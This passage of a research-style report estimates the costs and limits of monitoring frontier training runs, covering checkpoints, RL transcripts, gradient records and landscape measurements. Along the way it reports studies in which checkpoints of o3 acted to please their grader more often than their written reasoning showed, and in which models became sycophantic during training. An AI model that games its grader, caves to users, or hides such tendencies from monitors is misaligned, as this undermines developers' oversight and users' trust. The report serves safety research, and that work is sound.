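Storing four weights-only checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would cost $160 a month, so storage was not the reason for using so few. The coding-style tests alone needed 144 rounds of fine-tuning and about 600,000 test responses, so each extra checkpoint would have required 36 more rounds and about 150,000 more responses. A developer could reduce the amount of testing by measuring one style and one pair of authorities at many checkpoints, then running the full set of tests around any sudden change.

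A 2025 study of training against scheming had already used the early and late checkpoints, and keeping them let researchers study a new question a year later. Logged measurements would not have been enough, because the method requires training the checkpoint further. The method also detects more than reading the model's written reasoning does. On tests designed to encourage pleasing the grader, two of the checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. OpenAI had earlier found that such reasoning became more common over the same run.

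Outsiders can't check the o3 result directly, because the checkpoints are private. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is much smaller than frontier models, and its RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce the same tendency. The failed replication is good evidence that RL doesn't always make a model favour its grader, but weak evidence about o3.

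Højmark and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that developers should check for reward-seeking during training, not only after release. They note that Anthropic already does some of this monitoring. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes.

### What transcripts can explain

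Transcripts can help show why a behaviour became more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait spreads under selection. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's rate = Cov(w, t).

Here t is 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is over responses sampled from the old model. Because RL raises the probability of high-scoring responses, a trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in them, even if the grader doesn't score it.

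The paper first tests this on a simple policy that stores a separate probability for every action and whose reward depends only on a hidden quality score. As the equation predicts, traits that go along with quality become more common, and traits that tend to occur in low-quality actions become rarer. The paper then applies the equation to small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on different RL systems. The researchers hope to identify what makes misaligned traits spread, so that developers can change the cause instead of training against the traits themselves.

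This kind of analysis could fill part of the gap left by the o3 study. With transcripts from every step, researchers could label each transcript for a trait and calculate how strongly each type of task was rewarding that trait. A labelling model with 6 billion active parameters could process all the transcripts from one step of Yao and He's run for less than $2. Researchers could also add new labels years later.

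The rewards give only part of the answer, because training a neural network on one prompt also changes its responses to others. A habit learned from coding tasks could therefore appear in ordinary conversation, even though no reward favoured it there. To find such effects, researchers would need to run checkpoints on other prompts and compare the results with the trend in the training transcripts.

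### Measuring the landscape of reward

The usual estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the loss on fixed text. RL has no fixed text, because a model with different weights would write different responses. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the model's own. They prove that the central result of singular learning theory still holds under certain conditions. After n attempts at the task, the theory favours the region of weight space with the lowest value of

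n × regret + LLC × log n.

As in ordinary training, the balance shifts as n grows, and the theory predicts a jump from a simple policy to a more complex one that earns more reward.

Elliott and colleagues tested this on a small network that steers a mouse towards cheese in a grid. During training, the cheese was often in the top-left corner. The network first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner and pick up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 runs, the average LLC estimates for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329, and the estimate rose sharply at each transition. If a developer stopped training at the middle stage, the mouse would often find the cheese, but only because it was heading for the corner.

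The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. With a language model, researchers would have to estimate the average reward from generated responses, and generate new responses each time the sampler moved the weights. With 2,000 draws, as in the earlier MAI-Base-1 example, and 64 new rollouts per draw, one estimate in Yao and He's system would take as much generation and training work as about 90 RL steps, compared with four pretraining steps for the pretraining estimate. Sending the new weights to the text generators 2,000 times would take another ten hours. Each RL estimate would cost about $5,700, or 12% of the cost of a 1,000-step run.

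The theory offers a way to reuse old transcripts. If the sampler moves to new weights, each old transcript gets the weight

probability under the new weights / probability under the weights that wrote it.

This works for short tasks, but the ratio multiplies together the ratios for every token the model wrote. If the two sets of weights differ by an average KL divergence of k per token, and the small differences are roughly independent, the useful share of a sample of transcripts is about

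e^(−2·k·T),

where T is the number of tokens the model wrote in each. Yao and He's model wrote about 16,500 tokens per rollout. Even if k were only 0.0001, the transcripts would be worth about 4% of the same number of new ones. In their run, the generating and training programs differed by about 0.004 per token with the same weights, purely because they did the arithmetic differently. At that level, a few transcripts would dominate the average and the estimate would be useless.

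Practical RL algorithms limit these ratios or apply them to one token at a time, but an LLC estimate computed that way would no longer measure the regret in the theorem. Researchers could also measure the landscape of an ordinary prediction loss on saved transcripts. This would take about as much compute as the same measurement in pretraining and show how tightly the text constrains the weights, but it would leave out the reward.

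Another obstacle is that the theorem assumes the environment always responds to an action in the same way and the network can represent an optimal policy. Software tools, websites and human users don't always respond in the same way. The RL version of the LLC has shown promise on a small grid, but there is no evidence yet that it works for language models.

### Whether post-training only selects

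A serious objection to concentrating on post-training is that post-training may only select among dispositions that formed in pretraining. If so, a complete record of RL would show one disposition becoming dominant, but not how it formed during the much larger pretraining run.

The Price equation supports a version of this objection. If none of a model's responses show a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows the same limit in small language models trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games. RL made the models choose decisively where they had hedged, but only if they already tried the right action often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

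Studies of larger models also find that short RL runs mostly adjust what the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a fixed dictionary of features through a short run. The features that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting, such as mathematical symbols and breaks between reasoning steps. Adding them to the original model's activations reproduced most of the improvement. That improvement came largely from putting answers where the scoring program could find them. Verma likewise concludes that RL sharpens existing abilities instead of adding new ones.

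These results are weaker evidence about long runs. A fixed dictionary can only describe changes in features it already contains, so it would miss new features that formed during RL. Frontier models also go through far more RL. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further RL on Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive RL for coding, and reports gains of five to six points on many benchmarks.

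RL can also make a rare disposition common. At 1,393 rollouts per step, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about every seven steps, often enough for RL to reinforce it if it earns more reward. One that occurs once in ten million attempts would probably never appear in a 1,000-step run, unless training on related behaviours made it more likely. *Physics of RL* similarly shows, in a toy mathematical model, that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very unlikely. This happens if the training tasks are varied enough, because reward-seeking works on all of them.

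The objection is probably right that many dispositions begin before post-training, but post-training is no less important for that. A model that breaks its promises in 87% of cases is very different from one that does so once in 10,000, even if RL only amplified a tendency that was already there. For safety, a developer needs to know which tendencies RL is amplifying and which tasks are responsible, and the records from RL are the best source for both.

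The objection is still a good reason for developers to keep the last checkpoint from before RL. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* argues for studying models' alignment at this point, because RL can enlarge differences already present. A model's history can also be split between companies. Cognition's run began from weights that Moonshot AI had trained, so even a complete record of Cognition's steps would not show how K3 acquired its earlier habits.

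The earliest o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested already came from the RL run, so their results can't show whether the model favoured its grader before RL. A developer could repeat their test on the last checkpoint before RL. Storing that checkpoint would cost $40 a month for a trillion-parameter model. If it clearly favoured the grader, the preference would have begun in earlier training. If it showed no preference, researchers could search the RL transcripts for the tasks that first rewarded favouring the grader.

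## Three monitoring plans for one frontier run, and the limits money does not remove

A developer could combine these records in many ways. The three plans here show the range of prices. Each covers the pretraining of a model like MAI-Base-1 (962 billion parameters, 224,000 steps and about $17 million of processor time) and a subsequent RL run of 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

- The basic plan keeps about 150 weights-only checkpoints, close together early in training and further apart later.
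- The research plan keeps about 1,000 weights-only checkpoints, a compressed gradient for every pretraining passage, landscape measurements at each checkpoint, and the weights and transcripts from every step of post-training.
- The complete plan keeps the full state at every step.

| | Basic | Research | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 0.14–0.58 PB | 2.9–3.5 PB | 430–2,600 PB |
| Storage cost for a year | $0.03–0.14 million | $0.7–0.8 million | $100–620 million |
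| Extra computation | None | $0.9–4.5 million | None |
| Slowdown of pretraining | Up to 0.5% | 3–11% | From almost none to 390% |
| Total for the first year | $0.03–0.23 million | $1.6–5.3 million | $100–680 million |
| Share of training budget | 0.2–1.4% | 9–31% | 6 to 40 times the budget |
| Assumption that matters most | Important changes last longer than the gaps between checkpoints | Gradient records stay small in a mixture-of-experts model | How far the record can be compressed |

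The training budget here is only the processor cost of pretraining, so the shares of a developer's full budget would be smaller.

### What drives each price

The basic plan ranges from losslessly compressing two-byte weights at the low end to storing the four-byte master copy at the high end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that saving a 70-billion-parameter model stalls training for 30 to 60 seconds if training waits for the write, and for under a second if the copying happens in the background. At a minute each, 150 saves would stall training for only two and a half hours.

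Developers already save many of these checkpoints and would mainly have to stop deleting them. The basic plan would keep 288 terabytes of two-byte weights. It would take up a smaller share of the budget in larger runs, because the number of checkpoints stays the same. Storing 150 checkpoints of a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $720,000 a year, or less than 0.3% of the cost of a $250 million training run.

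Most of the research plan's cost comes from its least proven parts:

| Part of the research plan | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 checkpoints | $0.46 million |
| Record of every post-training step | $0.02–0.16 million |
| Compressed gradients, recorded during pretraining | $0.6–2.1 million |
| Landscape measurements, with the sampler tuned at ten checkpoints | $0.4–2.5 million |

The checkpoints and the post-training record together cost 3% to 4% of the training budget, and a developer with limited money should probably fund these first. Companies also have their own reasons to build much of the software. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), for instance, concerns bit-exact compression of weight changes for RL on trillion-parameter models.

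The gradient record is the riskiest item in the plan. Its estimated size is 116 kilobytes per passage, the size the one-bit method needed for a dense 32-billion-parameter model. If the record had to grow with the number of expert matrices, and MAI-Base-1 had about 20,000 experts, it would take 113 petabytes and cost $27 million a year. To stay within the plan, the developer could then record only about one passage in 130.

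Recording gradients also slows pretraining by 3% to 11%. *TierCheck* (2026) limits the loss of training speed to 3.5% in tests of its checkpointing system, and only the lowest estimate for gradient recording would meet that limit.

For the complete plan, the low estimate assumes that the developer stores two-byte gradients and rebuilds the full state from them. The slowdown depends on the storage system. If a save takes longer than a training step, it can't finish while the next step is computed, so it delays training. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) reports that saving the full state of a 1.2-billion-parameter model at every step, on four processors, raised the time per step from 1 second to 10. Standard background saving was even slower because it competed with training for the machine's memory and processor time. Sun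 and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.76 times as long with Gemini as with LayerCheck, although Gemini's developers had reported no slowdown.

These small tests require each machine to write data faster than a frontier run would. In the four-processor test, the machine had to write about 14 gigabytes per second to keep up. Four of MAI-Base-1's processors would need to write only 0.8 gigabytes per second, because the model is spread over 8,192 processors and each step takes longer. Local disks could handle that rate but would soon fill up, so the data would have to move to shared storage. If the shared system could write 320 gigabytes per second and training waited for every save, pretraining would take nearly five times as long.

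The cheapest version of the complete plan, which stores two-byte gradients from every step in an archive, would cost about $5 million a year. That is less than the table suggests and roughly the same as the most expensive version of the research plan. But the price includes no analysis, and replay from archived checkpoints could recover a hundred chosen windows of training for $1.4 million. The complete plan is therefore hard to justify unless training is too irregular to replay.

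### Delays and engineers' time

All these prices assume that the software works. Verma measured one checkpoint save that delayed training by about 770 seconds. If each of the basic plan's 150 saves took that long, the run would lose 32 hours, worth about $1.05 million, or 15 times the annual cost of storing the checkpoints. Verma also describes network storage so slow that a 152-gigabyte model took about 50 minutes to write. At that speed, writing one copy of MAI-Base-1's weights would take nearly 11 hours. In another case Verma describes, a setup error sent files to the wrong place without warning.

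A day on MAI-Base-1's cluster costs about $790,000 at the assumed prices, so a bug that stopped training for a day would cost more than eleven years of storage under the basic plan. An engineer paid for at $500,000 a year would also cost far more than the disks. Developers may therefore resist even a modest monitoring plan, particularly one that adds untested code to the training program. Copying finished checkpoints to separate machines for analysis is safer, since a failure there doesn't stop the run.

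### Who can see the checkpoints

Outside researchers rarely get intermediate checkpoints from frontier models, such as the private ones used in the o3 study. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the broadest study of an alignment problem across training, had to use open models. It examined 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines, and its comparisons of post-training routes covered models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

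A developer could instead run outsiders' experiments on its own machines and release only the results. This would suit landscape measurements, which produce about 33 gigabytes of losses per checkpoint, while the weights take up 1.92 terabytes. It could also work for tests that need further training, as the o3 study did. But the developer would decide which experiments to run, and outsiders would have to trust that it ran them correctly.

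Resolution, a nonprofit alignment organisation founded in 2026, expects that companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with groups that lack strong security. It adds that a company may be unable to share a model if others help decide who gets access.

Storing checkpoints calls for caution about security, because a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the released model. A checkpoint from before safety training could be more dangerous, because it may have the same abilities but fewer learned refusals. The research plan would retain many such checkpoints. Anyone who stole one base checkpoint and the log of later changes could rebuild the model at every step in the log.

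The risk depends more on how many people and machines can read the checkpoints than on how many copies exist, so a thousand copies in one well-protected system don't create a thousand times the risk of one. Encrypted archives would limit access and cost about a twentieth as much as readable storage, but they would also make the checkpoints harder to study. Each developer therefore has to decide how many to keep in readable storage.

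### Who reads the results

Measuring 20,000 components at 1,000 checkpoints would produce 20 million readings. A test with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would then produce about 2,000 false leads. One person spending a day on each would need almost nine years to check them all. Testing each with a $31,000 replay would cost $62 million, more than three times the cost of training the model.

Software can already do much of the measuring. Ji and colleagues measured 22,176 component-checkpoint pairs in Pythia-1B, using AI tools to help write the software and run the experiments. They contrast these measurements with finding circuits, which researchers still do by hand, one task and checkpoint at a time. Software can measure a change in the loss landscape, but the measurement doesn't show which computation changed. To interpret their results, Ji and colleagues relied on the bracket circuit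 they had already identified.

AI agents could take on more of this work, such as repeating a measurement on fresh text, searching the RL transcripts around a change, and discarding leads that fail simple checks. Resolution argues that coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, and that progress in mathematics has made some theoretical work possible. Its plan is to use proofs and experiments together to filter out false progress.

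However, Resolution thinks current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which experiments are worth running. Mistakes in that judgement are hard to catch because no simple test exposes them. Resolution is not confident that automated research will succeed in time, even if the AI systems doing it are not scheming. In monitoring, automation is therefore most useful where another measurement can check the answer. An agent could reliably report that a score changed at step 80,000, but its explanation of why would need support from an intervention or replay.

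### Timaeus's scaling record

Timaeus, the main organisation behind the landscape methods, began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. In its 2025 plan, Timaeus said its work on models with billions of parameters had removed its main concerns about tractability, partly because large models needed so few draws. It intended to reach tens of billions of parameters that year, and possibly hundreds of billions, which it expected to be enough for the most advanced models.

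The largest published applications since then have been smaller. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward-model experiment by Wang and colleagues reached 9 billion in September 2026, and its test on a 27-billion-parameter model involved no new landscape measurements. MAI-Base-1 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model measured. The 9B study also sampled around a single finished model, so it did not test following a model's development at that scale.

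Processor costs alone probably don't explain the gap. Measuring the 9B model cost about $8,000. If computation scaled with active parameters, the same measurement on MAI-Base-1 would cost about $31,000, and ten times as many draws would cost only $310,000. Limited access, a shortage of engineers and doubts about the sampling are plausible explanations. Companies may also have done larger studies without publishing them.

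The two sides of the scaling dispute therefore partly disagree about what scaling means. Timaeus has good grounds for saying that sampling a large model is affordable. Ji and colleagues question whether the samples describe the model that researchers meant to study, and a larger budget doesn't settle that. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have little theoretical control over how closely their samples match the intended distribution.

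### Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and members of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute formed Resolution, first called Sequent. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The head of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026). The same funder had given Timaeus two grants totalling $3.5 million in 2025, according to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

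Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model's good behaviour in tests will continue in situations that nobody can test beforehand. Its research includes singular learning theory, scalable oversight (in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones) and the study of the personas that models adopt. It argues that these areas depend on each other. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

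The grant could pay for the most expensive version of the research plan 30 times over. But Resolution plans only small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs", so it would still need a developer's checkpoints. Its launch announcement says that by staying outside the AI companies it gives up access to models and visibility into training, among other things. In return, it expects to be able to speak out more easily if its research shows that alignment is harder than the companies think.

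In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Resolution's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving described an experiment that would avoid this problem. Researchers would train a small model repeatedly, changing its course at points where training could go either way. About 1,000 checkpoints would form a branching map, with some branches leading to good behaviour and others to bad. Researchers could then look for early signs of which branch a run would take and test different training methods on the map. For a billion-parameter model, 1,000 full checkpoints would take up 12 terabytes and cost $240 a month to store. Irving said the map would not give full confidence about superintelligent systems, but he thought it could improve understanding fairly quickly.

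### Changes too small or gradual to detect

Even with good access, researchers might miss the changes that matter for alignment. A large transition, such as the formation of induction heads, is relatively easy to find because it affects how the whole network computes. Small networks also show much narrower transitions, for example when they start to represent several features with the same neurons. If transitions come in every size, better tools should gradually reveal smaller ones. But there could instead be a few obvious transitions and many tiny ones, with a wide gap in size between them. The tiny ones would take far more computation to detect, and if they included everything relevant to alignment, studying transitions would do little for safety.

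Ji and colleagues found several reasons to take this possibility seriously. Pythia-1B learned bracket matching gradually and only partly, reaching about 60% accuracy. Most components followed the same broad trend in curvature. For a typical pair of components, curvature over training had a rank correlation of 0.91, while the effects of removing them had a rank correlation of 0.47.

The eight attention heads in the first layer were even harder to monitor individually. Removing all eight together did far more damage than the total from removing each one alone. Changes in their combined curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the effects of removing single heads, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight. An ability spread across many components could therefore grow while each component seemed unimportant.

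However, some changes relevant to alignment are easy to see. Huang and Cai studied sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. They gave the model short moral stories, including one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and inserted a verdict as though the model had already given it. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. The score is how much more often, in percentage points, the model dropped its verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

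| Model | How the score changed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Rose from 24 to 59 within 2,000 steps, when instruction data entered mid-training |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Already present at the first checkpoint measured, with no lasting trend over the next 52 |
| Apertus v1 8B | Stayed between 8 and 26 in pretraining, then rose from 10 to 27 during supervised fine-tuning |

An alarm based on this score would have detected the change in OLMo-3, and a comparison before and after fine-tuning would have revealed the one in Apertus. Developers would have needed earlier checkpoints for K2-Horizon.

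Models with similar average scores often gave in to pressure on different questions. This pattern across questions formed mostly in post-training, and pretraining checkpoints usually predicted little about which questions would affect the released model. For Tülu-3 8B, Huang and Cai first predicted the pattern from how models answered without pressure. Adding the model's own checkpoint from after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. The base model predicted much more for five OLMo-3 models that went straight from pretraining to RL.

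These results support keeping post-training checkpoints, but they also show that a monitor can miss a large change by averaging over it. Timaeus addresses this by measuring in finer detail, moving from the whole model to separate components and then to individual training examples. This should reveal smaller changes, but it also produces more readings to check. No published study has used these finer measurements to find an unknown alignment problem in a frontier model.

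A gradual change is in some ways easier to study than a small, sudden one, because widely spaced checkpoints will capture it if the test is sensitive enough. If a harmful behaviour slowly rose from one response in 10,000 to two, researchers would need about 240,000 responses from each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 tokens per response, generating that many at all 1,000 checkpoints in the research plan would take about 0.3% as much arithmetic as pretraining MAI-Base-1, though generating text uses processors much less efficiently than pretraining does. A developer could afford this, but it would need to know in advance which behaviour to look for.
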